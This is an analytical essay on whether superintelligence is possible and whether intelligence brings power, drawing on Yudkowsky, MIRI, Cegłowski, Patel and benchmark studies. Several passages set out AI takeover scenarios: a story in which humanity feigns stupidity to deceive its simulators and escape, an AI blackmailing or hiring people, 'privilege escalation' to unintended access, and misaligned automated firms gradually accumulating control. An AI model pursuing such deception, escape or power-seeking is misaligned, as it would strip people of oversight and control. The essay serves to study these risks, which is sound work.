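One night the stars begin to flicker. One star changes each second, becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the timing looks regular only from Earth. People record the changes as a string of bits. After about four and a half hours the string starts to roughly repeat, which suggests a grid with 512 cells in each row and 32 bits in each cell. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 256 rows have arrived. The message is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

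Neighbouring cells in a row resemble each other more than neighbouring cells in a column. This counts against the obvious guess, that the grid is a picture in which each cell is a coloured dot, because an ordinary flat picture on a symmetrical grid shouldn't show such a difference. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a view of objects in a space with five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. The scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224, to check that a theory does more than fit the data it came from.

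Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory, with the objects slightly moved, and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. Physicists work out equations for the motion, but have to make major changes to them when the third grid arrives after another ten years. The fourth adds little, and from the fifth onwards the grids look almost exactly as expected.

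The third grid matters so much because it takes three pictures to measure an acceleration. If an object is at positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ in pictures taken a time t apart, its acceleration is roughly

$$\frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{t^2}.$$

In his best-known claim about superintelligence, Yudkowsky writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that weighs evidence by the rules of probability, would think of general relativity by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple. It might not prefer the theory to Newton's, but it would be considering it. The third frame is the first that can show acceleration, since one frame gives only a position and two give a speed.

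He explained the next day why he had used a whole civilisation. If he had described one superintelligence looking through a webcam, readers would have asked how it could know what a two-dimensional picture was, instead of trying to solve the machine's problem themselves. When human scientists face the problem, readers can see how one might start solving it.

By the end of the story, humanity, the reader's own side, is the dangerous one. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who run our universe as a simulation and are trying to teach humanity the word for "rock". Humanity pretends to be stupid too, persuades them to give it access to their internet, and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. Counting from when the senders began to speak, all this takes three days of their time and half a billion years of humanity's.

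That makes the humans about sixty billion times as fast as the senders, while Amodei's geniuses are ten to a hundred times as fast as people. The story is therefore mostly about speed and numbers, the two forms of superintelligence that Einstein already helps people picture. It shows how much ordinary geniuses might learn from little data with almost unlimited time, but not how a better kind of mind would do it in a moment.

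The claim about the apple is also weaker than it sounds. One reader complained that Yudkowsky never said how much the machine knew beforehand or how sharp the picture was, and both matter. At thirty frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres by the third frame. Newton's and Einstein's theories give distances that differ by at most a billionth of that, less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect that difference, so the machine would have to think of general relativity for some other reason, such as its mathematical simplicity.

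Yudkowsky says Einstein did something like this. According to *Einstein's Speed*, he had almost no data on where Newton's theory failed except an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which he used only as a final check. He reached his theory by asking what kind of law would fit with the other laws of physics. This is good evidence that a mind can get further on existing data than most scientists do. But Einstein had learned those other laws from generations of experimenters, and a machine that had seen only an apple would lack that knowledge.

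Later in the story, the humans face a different problem: they have to understand the senders well enough to deceive them. Another reader at Overcoming Bias argued that a few facts about a species' senses and surroundings would fit many different psychologies, so they wouldn't be enough to work out how to manipulate it. An AI trained on human writing would have far more evidence about human psychology than the people in the story have about the senders'.

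Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. He argues that this limit is far beyond anything scientists achieve. Reaching it would require an ideal method called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight and updates them all on each observation. This would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its evidence efficiently. Some outcomes also depend on chance or on facts that nobody has recorded, which better reasoning can't supply.

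### Neurons and electronics

Brains also have physical limits that machines don't share. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a comparison from Bostrom's 2014 book, which gives these figures:

| | Human brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one element | 200 per second | 2 billion per second | 10 million |
| Speed of signals | 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 2.5 million |
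| Largest size with a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row gives the largest size at which a system can still work as a single unit if a signal has to cross it and return within a hundredth of a second. A nerve signal travels 1.2 metres in that time, so a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be up to about a thousand kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

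Biology stops brains from growing even to 60 centimetres. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says there are very likely diminishing returns to adding brain cells, partly because they use so much energy. Communication uses four fifths of the human cortex's energy. This could help explain why no human has ever been far to the right on Yudkowsky's line, but a computer with its own power station wouldn't face the same limit.

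The first row of the table exaggerates the difference, because a neuron does more than a transistor. Tim Dettmers (2015) criticised estimates of the brain's computing power that rely on old neuroscience. Newer work had found that the connections between neurons process information themselves, and that neurons can learn even when they don't fire.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares try to allow for this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could do the work of a million spikes a second. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so the machine would think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

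They call the assumption generous and don't mean it as an estimate of what it takes to simulate a whole neuron. The calculation covers only the information a spike carries and leaves out the work of deciding whether to fire. They would be surprised if that decision took many more than a thousand steps in a row, but they say scientists have no agreed figure. The calculation also assumes that someone knows how to make transistors do what brains do. So the 10,000 figure is an argument about what physics allows and doesn't estimate how fast any particular AI would run.

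Yudkowsky expects better ways of thinking to be a bigger advantage than speed, though they are much harder to quantify. He wrote in 2013 that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and that humans didn't come to dominate the planet by having the fastest neurons. Bostrom, by contrast, counts a fast enough human mind as a speed superintelligence.

The 2025 supplement makes the same distinction. It first describes geniuses who think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and share experiences, and then adds that this is before any improvement in the quality of their thought. It argues that a strong advantage in only one or two respects might be decisive, as it was for the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered. But because the brains were so similar, the example shows the value of better technology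 and planning, and is little evidence of how much a better brain would add.

Elsewhere in the supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* defines superintelligence as AI that vastly outstrips human intelligence, and assumes that no person or group could compete with it in any practically important field. This standard is stricter than Bostrom's, which requires a mind to beat only the best individuals. The definition clarifies what the authors are warning about, but it can't show that such minds are possible.

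### A line without units

All this makes it very unlikely that human brains are the best possible minds, or that the limit of intelligence lies just above Einstein. Evolution adapted our brains to other work, their parts are slow and must fit inside a small skull, and they fail at tasks that cheap machines do perfectly.

Yudkowsky's diagram draws a long line to Einstein's right, but the line has no units. One Overcoming Bias reader asked whether Einstein was 20% smarter than he was, or three times, or ten times, and pointed out that any of these could be correct on some scale. Without units, nobody can use the diagram to work out how many more diseases a mind further along the line would cure, or how many more wars it would win. The diagram also has no dates. There could be a great deal of room above human intelligence whether someone builds a better mind next year or nobody manages it for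 a century. The critical essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* lists enormous room for better hardware and software among the assumptions that lead to his forecast of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky admits that much of what he placed on the right-hand side of the scale came from science fiction. His examples include Jupiter Brains, which he read about when he was twelve, and Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's novels that deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone has connected its data banks. He calls this the "logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence". He still thinks such stories help, because people who have never imagined anything above Einstein tend to treat him as the top of the scale. One reader replied that it is alarming when the best introduction to a supposedly academic field is science fiction. Yudkowsky also warns in the same essay that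 anyone who imagines what a superintelligence would say is only listening to their own mind.

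## The view that genius gives little power over the world

Even if minds far better than Einstein's are possible, they might not be dangerous, because intelligence might not bring much power. Some sceptics accept the comparison with human geniuses and find it reassuring, since history's cleverest people have rarely been its rulers.

### An unwilling cat

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk at a web conference in Zagreb, the developer Maciej Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour and look for ways to persuade it, but if the cat didn't want to go in, he could do nothing about it, despite being much more intelligent. Cegłowski expected the objection that Hawking's disability made the example unfair. He answered that an AI would also start without a body, on a server somewhere, and would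 have to talk to people to achieve its goals.

Einstein could at least have grabbed the cat, but the outcome would then depend on his strength and its claws, and physics wouldn't help him. Groups of people with modern weapons can fail too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered and got away.

Cegłowski leaves open how far intelligence can exceed the human level. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. But he argues that a large gap doesn't guarantee control. It might even make control harder, since a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a person than we are at thinking like a cat.

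The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to the talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argued that an AI with only an internet connection could trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers and copy itself. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could hire someone to put the cat there. Einstein could also get the cat in without force, if he had time to train it with rewards. People are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so they can be persuaded, hired or blackmailed with words alone.

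As for the emus, MIRI argued that repeated contests favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. They have also developed genetically modified mosquitoes that have only sons, which could eventually wipe out a species.

MIRI is right about the cat, because the example works only if Hawking has no assistant and Einstein has no treats, and most pet cats do reach the vet eventually. But people will put a cat in a carrier for money because the job is harmless. They might refuse a more suspicious job, or report whoever offered it. People have also been fighting rats for thousands of years, and rats are still common. So MIRI's reply shows that a mind without a body can get ordinary things done, but not how much it could do against people trying to stop it.

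Cegłowski also mentioned a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but lie around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. He suggested that an AI might be equally unambitious. MIRI answered that companies have obvious commercial reasons to build systems that solve many practical problems, and no such reason to build one that only plays World of Warcraft.

### Why physicists do not run the world

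The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued from politics instead, in his essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). When someone asked him what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

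If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures for either correlation.

Each definition causes a problem for anyone who infers danger from AI's progress. If intelligence means getting what you want, a superintelligence is powerful by definition, but an AI that gets better at mathematics isn't necessarily becoming more intelligent in that sense. If it means abstract skill, AI is clearly becoming more intelligent, but not necessarily more powerful.

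Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers are making AI smarter by training it on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think skill at these tasks is strongly correlated with power. He thinks games have confused people about this, because Go and Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. He says power in the real world comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority.

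A LessWrong post, *intelligence as privilege escalation*, calls power that depends on having the right credentials "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because the bank responds to his password and signature, and nobody could work out a random password by thinking about the world. The author thinks intelligence helps people get access that nobody meant to give them, as a hacker does. The author suspects that a superintelligence could gain enormous power this way, but isn't sure that any human has ever gained power so drastically and rapidly. Doing so may also become harder as people protect more of the world with passwords and similar locks.

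Authority is only part of the explanation, because people have to get it somehow. Stalin was a cobbler's son who rose to supreme power partly by using a party post to appoint his allies. That took considerable skill, though it was political rather than scientific. His career supports Patel's claim that power depends on other people's cooperation, but it also suggests someone with the right abilities can win that cooperation from a very low starting point.

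### Clever people and clever countries

Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals, an idea he takes from the economist Garett Jones. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones reported that within a country, people who score 15 points higher on IQ tests earn about 15% more, or perhaps less. In one study in rural Pakistan, the figure was 13%. Across countries, a difference of 15 points went with 150% higher productivity.

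Jones offers four explanations. People who score higher tend to save more, which gives their country more capital. They cooperate more in experimental games, and they are more likely to support policies that favour markets and trade. They may also be better at making products that a single mistake can ruin. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

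An invented example shows how the last explanation could make skill worth more to a group than to one of its members. Suppose a product takes twenty steps, each done by a different worker, and one mistake makes it worthless. The share of products that work when every worker is 95% reliable, when one of them improves to 99%, and when all of them do is:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%, \qquad 0.95^{19} \times 0.99 \approx 37\%, \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 82\%.$$

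One better worker hardly changes the result, but twenty better workers more than double it.

Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and, Patel says, lies in an unmarked pauper's grave. Having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build a global empire.

Jones's comparison between countries relies on very poor data. His 2011 paper uses estimates of national IQ by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who described himself as a "scientific racist". According to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*, Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, is asking journals to retract papers that use these estimates. She has listed 174 such papers, and by late 2025 her efforts had led to two retractions. She says the samples are unrepresentative and, in some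 countries, include relatively many children or rural people. A London School of Economics blog article (LSE, 2023) adds that nobody has explained how Lynn chose his samples. In sub-Saharan Africa, the ones he included showed lower ability than the ones he left out. All such IQ tests also disadvantage people with little or no schooling.

In his 2015 book *Hive Mind*, Jones also uses international school tests in mathematics, science and reading. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko had found a similar pattern in earlier tests of this kind. A country's scores predicted its growth much better than a person's scores predicted their wages. But they thought the simple comparison between countries overstated how much of the growth the scores caused. Wealth can also raise test scores. Jones cites studies linking lead, arsenic and poor nutrition to lower scores in children, and poor countries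 have more of these problems.

Patel doesn't need the 150% figure, because nobody disputes that Britain achieved more than Trevithick could have alone. But without good data on countries, Patel has far less evidence about how much a smarter group outperforms an equally large and well-equipped group of ordinary people.

He concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and that this is a better picture of the future than a single AI outthinking everyone. He described such firms in an earlier essay, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). He wrote there that people focus too much on how smart each model will be, and too little on the collective advantages AIs will have because people can copy, merge and scale them. The blog suggested that he might have been reading Jones.

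### Power from accumulated culture

Cegłowski also argued that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation, and that people wrongly treat it as a property of individual minds. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, it would be centuries before they could start making microchips again.

The writer David Chapman applies a similar argument to the whole species in his online book *Better without AI*. People who worry about AI often say that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so something smarter than humans would have power over us. Chapman replies that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made humans much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture evolved. He thinks the dramatic gains since the industrial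 revolution almost certainly didn't come from higher innate intelligence either.

Vinding (2020) makes much the same case in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Early humans presumably had roughly our potential to learn mathematics and science, but they couldn't fulfil it without a culture to teach them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also attribute most of modern people's power to technology.

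Chapman's dates are too late, because people with fire, spears and warm clothing had spread to every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees remained in Africa. Those tools were also products of culture, so his main point still holds. People with the same kind of brain can have very little power or a great deal, depending on what earlier generations left them.

But as Bostrom pointed out, chimpanzees can't match people even with intensive training. Culture could accumulate only in minds that could absorb it and add to it, so intelligence was necessary for human power but not enough. A slightly better ability to learn from others might have made an enormous difference over thousands of generations.

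An AI also wouldn't start from the Stone Age, as the *Superintelligence FAQ* noted in its comparison with lions, and MIRI pointed out that whatever one copy learned could quickly reach the others. This answers much of Chapman's argument, because the slow part of human history is over and an AI can read its results. But not all of culture is in books. An AI that had read everything about making chips would still need a chip factory's machines, suppliers and experienced staff.

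### Small differences and large gaps

Patel compares people with other people, who all have very similar brains. One reader of his essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, suggesting that intelligence may matter a lot for gaining power even though charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks matter too.

A simple model shows why this is compatible with physicists not running the world. Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation r between them. If someone is z standard deviations above average in intelligence, their expected power, also in standard deviations above average, is

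$$r \times z.$$

Suppose r is 0.2, an invented figure that makes intelligence a small help. A one-in-a-million genius is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in intelligence, so their expected power is only 0.95 standard deviations above average, which is more than about 83% of people have. The formula also works in the other direction. The most powerful of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in power, but their expected intelligence would be only about 1.3 above average, an IQ of about 119. In this example, extra intelligence makes people more powerful on average, but the most powerful person is probably far from a genius.

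So the fact that physicists don't rule is weak evidence that a very large increase in intelligence would bring little power, though it doesn't show that such an increase would bring a lot. On the same straight line, a mind would have to be about 32 standard deviations above average in intelligence for its expected power to match that of the most powerful person alive. No human is close to that, so human data can't show whether the line would continue, flatten or steepen.

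Cegłowski's cat example is less vulnerable to this objection because the gap between people and cats is huge. But people as a species do control where cats live and whether they breed, even if one person can't get a particular cat into a carrier. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answered that an AI could have a decisive advantage without being all-powerful, just as humans have one over chimpanzees despite important limits on human power.

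### One mind with both kinds of skill

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nerds don't run the world. But in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from popular people. They argue that charisma comes from the brain, just as engineering skill does, so a superintelligence would have both.

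This clarifies what they mean by superintelligence, but it doesn't show that current methods will produce it. Patel already accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills. He doubts that training on coding and similar tasks will provide them.

A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that a great physicist may know nothing about how society works, while a politician may command huge resources without understanding what science could do with them. An AI trained on the right data, the reader suggested, could have both the physicist's understanding and the politician's social sense, and thousands of cooperating copies of it could pursue its goals. Nothing Patel says about physicists rules this out, since people have only one career's worth of time and most physicists don't spend it trying to gain office.

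Some evidence suggests that abstract ability carries over into dealing with people. Jones describes two experiments at Vanderbilt University with students who had taken the GMAT, a business-school admissions test. In the first, pairs of students haggled over the price of tin, and those with higher scores did no better. In the second, students playing a shopping-mall developer and a large store negotiated a complicated contract covering price, opening hours, subletting and who would pay for the escalator. Pairs with higher average scores were better at finding terms that increased the total value of the deal, and the scores predicted this better than any of the personality traits the researchers measured.

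This suggests that abstract ability helps when people have to keep many details in mind. But finding a deal that is better for both sides is different from gaining power over someone, and the scores made no difference in the simple contest over price. The students had also spent their whole lives dealing with other people, so the experiments can't show what an AI would learn about people from writing code.

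MIRI has a more general reason to expect skills to carry over. The abilities that let people build submarines and particle accelerators must have evolved to solve very different problems, so at least some problem-solving ability is general. An AI that learns to plan a large software project may learn something about planning a political campaign. It will also have learned about persuasion from the human writing in its training data. Practice at politics may be harder to get, because a computer can test a program in seconds, but a political alliance may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can run the same election over and over.

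A better test would be to train one model further on only coding and science, then see whether it became better at persuading people, building alliances and keeping their trust. Neither Patel nor his critics offer such a test, so it is still unclear whether this training builds political skill. Companies can also train models directly for sales, negotiation or management, which are economically valuable too, so Patel's doubt about coding gives little reassurance about AI in general.

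### A firm made of copies

Another reader accepted Patel's view that groups of AIs will outcompete everyone else, but thought this shouldn't reassure anyone. A human alone on the savannah isn't very powerful, but a large enough group is. A single AI is already a group in this sense, because it can copy itself and transfer its memories, and AIs can communicate with each other much more easily than with people.

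MIRI had similarly argued in 2017 that a firm of AIs could expand by copying code onto more hardware, whereas a human company has to find and vet new staff.

On this reply, Patel's strongest point is a reason not to find his essay comforting. If intelligence is useful mainly in groups, a mind that can become a group of copies has an advantage that Trevithick never had. Copies of one model might also trust each other more easily than people do. But they might all make the same mistakes, which could be a serious problem in a process where one mistake ruins the product.

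But an AI that cooperates with copies of itself would still need electricity, factories and legal permission to operate, which other people control. A successful firm can pay for these. Customers and suppliers don't have to trust its motives much, as long as it delivers what they want and pays its bills. The firm could become richer and more important to the economy without deceiving anyone, and its owners would have good reasons to give the AI more control.

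AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines an argument in which AI systems could take control gradually by accumulating power and resources. Patel's automated firms could do this. If their goals were misaligned, normal capitalist competition could still leave people with little control, though more slowly and visibly than a secret plot would. Governments would have longer to respond, but they might hesitate to restrict firms that supplied much of their tax revenue.

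## The view that AI ability has a different shape from human ability

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where Einstein belongs on the line that starts with the village idiot, but both took the line for granted. Other critics think no point on the line describes an AI, because an AI can be far above Einstein at one task and below the village idiot at another. Researchers call this an uneven ability profile, or jaggedness.

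### Ranking a squirrel and a gorilla

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the idea that intelligence lies on a single line. If it did, scientists could rank a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but they have no measurement for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though its mind is weak in other ways. Machines have similar mixtures of strengths and weaknesses. A calculator excels at arithmetic and a search engine memorises billions of pages, but nobody calls either of them superhuman. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

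Suppose a person scores 50 on a science test and 50 on a test of handling objects, while an AI scores 95 and 20. If both tests count equally, the AI's average is 57.5, which is higher than the person's 50. If handling objects counts twice as much, the AI's average drops to 45, which is lower than the person's. The scores alone don't determine which weights are right.

But an AI that scored 95 and 51 would rank higher under any weights, so having many dimensions makes only some comparisons arbitrary. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because it requires a mind that beats the best humans in practically every field.

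Kelly's case therefore depends on his prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares minds with physical machines, which as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than people, though two hundred years after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He also cites the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, and concludes that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would.

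The rule is sound, but a general mind only has to beat people, not specialised machines. A Swiss Army knife cuts worse than a chef's knife but much better than fingernails. An AI can also have far more computing power than a brain, and it can use a calculator. Kelly admitted at the end of his essay that he could be wrong, and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero.

### Strange intelligence

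Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) developed a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They criticize what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often rely on this model because they need a single quantity that can grow exponentially.

In their own nonlinear model, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. Both ranges are enormous, and there is no natural way to list or weight the goals and environments. They write that one formula might give an AI an intelligence of 3.56, but somebody else could always propose an equally plausible formula with a very different result. They call a mind that thinks like ours a familiar intelligence. They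 expect AI to be a strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make.

An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, though people easily tell them apart. On the linear model, this one mistake places the classifier far below us, because anything at our level should manage what we find easy, whereas on the nonlinear model it is only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Brilliant results, such as a high score on an IQ test, are equally limited as evidence. Such a score may go with wider abilities in people, but in an AI it is good evidence only of skill at that kind of puzzle.

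Chilson and Schwitzgebel are writing about single results and small sets of tasks. A system that failed at hundreds of unrelated tasks would be less general by their definition too. Their argument is also weaker when abilities are correlated, because one result is then evidence about others.

### Why one line works for people

Human abilities do go together. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The general factor is the weighted combination of the tests that captures as much of this variation as one number can. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, its share is

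$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

Twelve tests with correlations of 0.4 give 45%. If the tests were unrelated, the share would be only 8%.

This is why the line works acceptably for people. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.4, people who score three standard deviations above average on one will, on average, score 1.2 standard deviations above average on the other. A teacher who meets a brilliant young mathematician can reasonably expect them to write well, though not brilliantly.

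Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The models' scores correlate even more strongly than people's do. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73 with one another and that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a general factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

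Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks, counting one model at different effort settings as several versions. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the largest component accounted for 79% of the variation. Zhu also predicted versions' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from their average on the other eleven. This average explained 77% of the variation, and replacing it with three separate factors raised the figure only to 81%.

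So one strong score does predict others among AI models. This strong general factor doesn't necessarily contradict Kelly, because the correlations compare models with each other and not with people. The models could still have a profile of abilities that no human has. Suppose each new model gains ten points in science and one point in handling objects. The two scores would correlate perfectly, yet the latest model could be excellent at science and still very poor at handling objects.

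The correlations also have different causes. Krakauer points out that models aren't a random sample from a population, as people in a psychological study roughly are. Developers design each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text and target benchmarks they already know. Early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the correlation but far from all. The choice of tests matters too. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis, and none of the remaining twelve involved handling objects.

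Models may also be starting to specialise. In Krakauer's data, the general factor peaked at 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% among later ones, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov et al., 2025) found that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis with a second component, "Claudiness", which is the combination of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics that was common in Anthropic's Claude models. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.

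### One model's strengths and weaknesses

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found it strong in science, but in a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. At that rate, a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 16. Artificial Analysis also had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. Astra did better than any other model, but succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts.

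Astra did much better at a historical puzzle. Inc. Russia reports that the Canadian historian Mark Humphries asked it who had drawn an unsigned album of sketches from 1808. In 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, the vicomte de Chabot, after finding a crucial footnote in a 2014 dissertation. Humphries then ordered the archival documents and found a diary entry in which de Chabot described making one of the drawings.

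A historian who could do this in 22 minutes would presumably also know when to say "I don't know", and wouldn't need a separate test to show that they could use their hands. People expect these abilities to come together because in humans they usually do. Calling Astra "as clever as Einstein", or as clever as any other person, would therefore mislead people about at least some of its abilities.

### Excellent students and Einsteins

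Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks models lack one ability that geniuses have. His essay *The Einstein AI model* (2025) replied to Amodei's forecast of a century of scientific progress in five to ten years. Wolf wrote that he had been a straight-A student and was shocked to discover during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions but couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and he found it hard to question what he had learned.

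Wolf thinks breakthroughs come from asking a question nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the earth goes round the sun. He thinks people wrongly imagine a genius as a very good student with even better marks. Amodei had cited the long delay before biologists saw the potential of CRISPR as a sign that talent is scarce, while Wolf cites the same discovery as an example of a new question. Wolf argues that AI developers measure progress with very hard questions that already have answers, and train models to be helpful and agreeable. He says that if this continues, Amodei's country of geniuses will be "a country of yes-men on servers".

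Wolf's biographical evidence is weak. He mentions that Einstein failed his first attempt at the entrance exam for the ETH, the technical university in Zurich, but Einstein was about two years younger than the usual candidate and did extremely well in mathematics and physics. Von Neumann was outstanding both as a student and as a researcher. Still, many excellent students become ordinary researchers, so skill at studying and skill at research are at least partly separate in people, and they might be more separate in a machine.

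In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind offers a reason why AI ability would have a different shape from human ability. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction draws conclusions from given rules, and abduction invents an explanation. He thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. They can also pick the most likely explanation from a list, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he thinks they can't invent an explanation of a kind that nobody has yet put into words.

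Zahavy's example is general relativity. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions. But models learn by reducing errors, and Newton's theory had almost none apart from the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy expects an AI would also have blamed an undiscovered planet. Einstein instead imagined how it would feel to fall freely or stand in an accelerating lift, and Zahavy thinks this kind of leap depends on having a body.

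Einstein worked on a contradiction between two theories rather than an error in the data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows nothing to travel faster than light. A reader of the physics journals could have found this contradiction without a body or a telescope. Resolving it was much harder, and most physicists of the time didn't try.

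### Training a model on the world before relativity

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for human-level AI by training a system on all human knowledge up to 1911, then seeing whether it invents general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. He described the test at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), and said current systems don't generate hypotheses of this calibre. NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected that the test sets the standard at superintelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. Musk has a point, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed the test.

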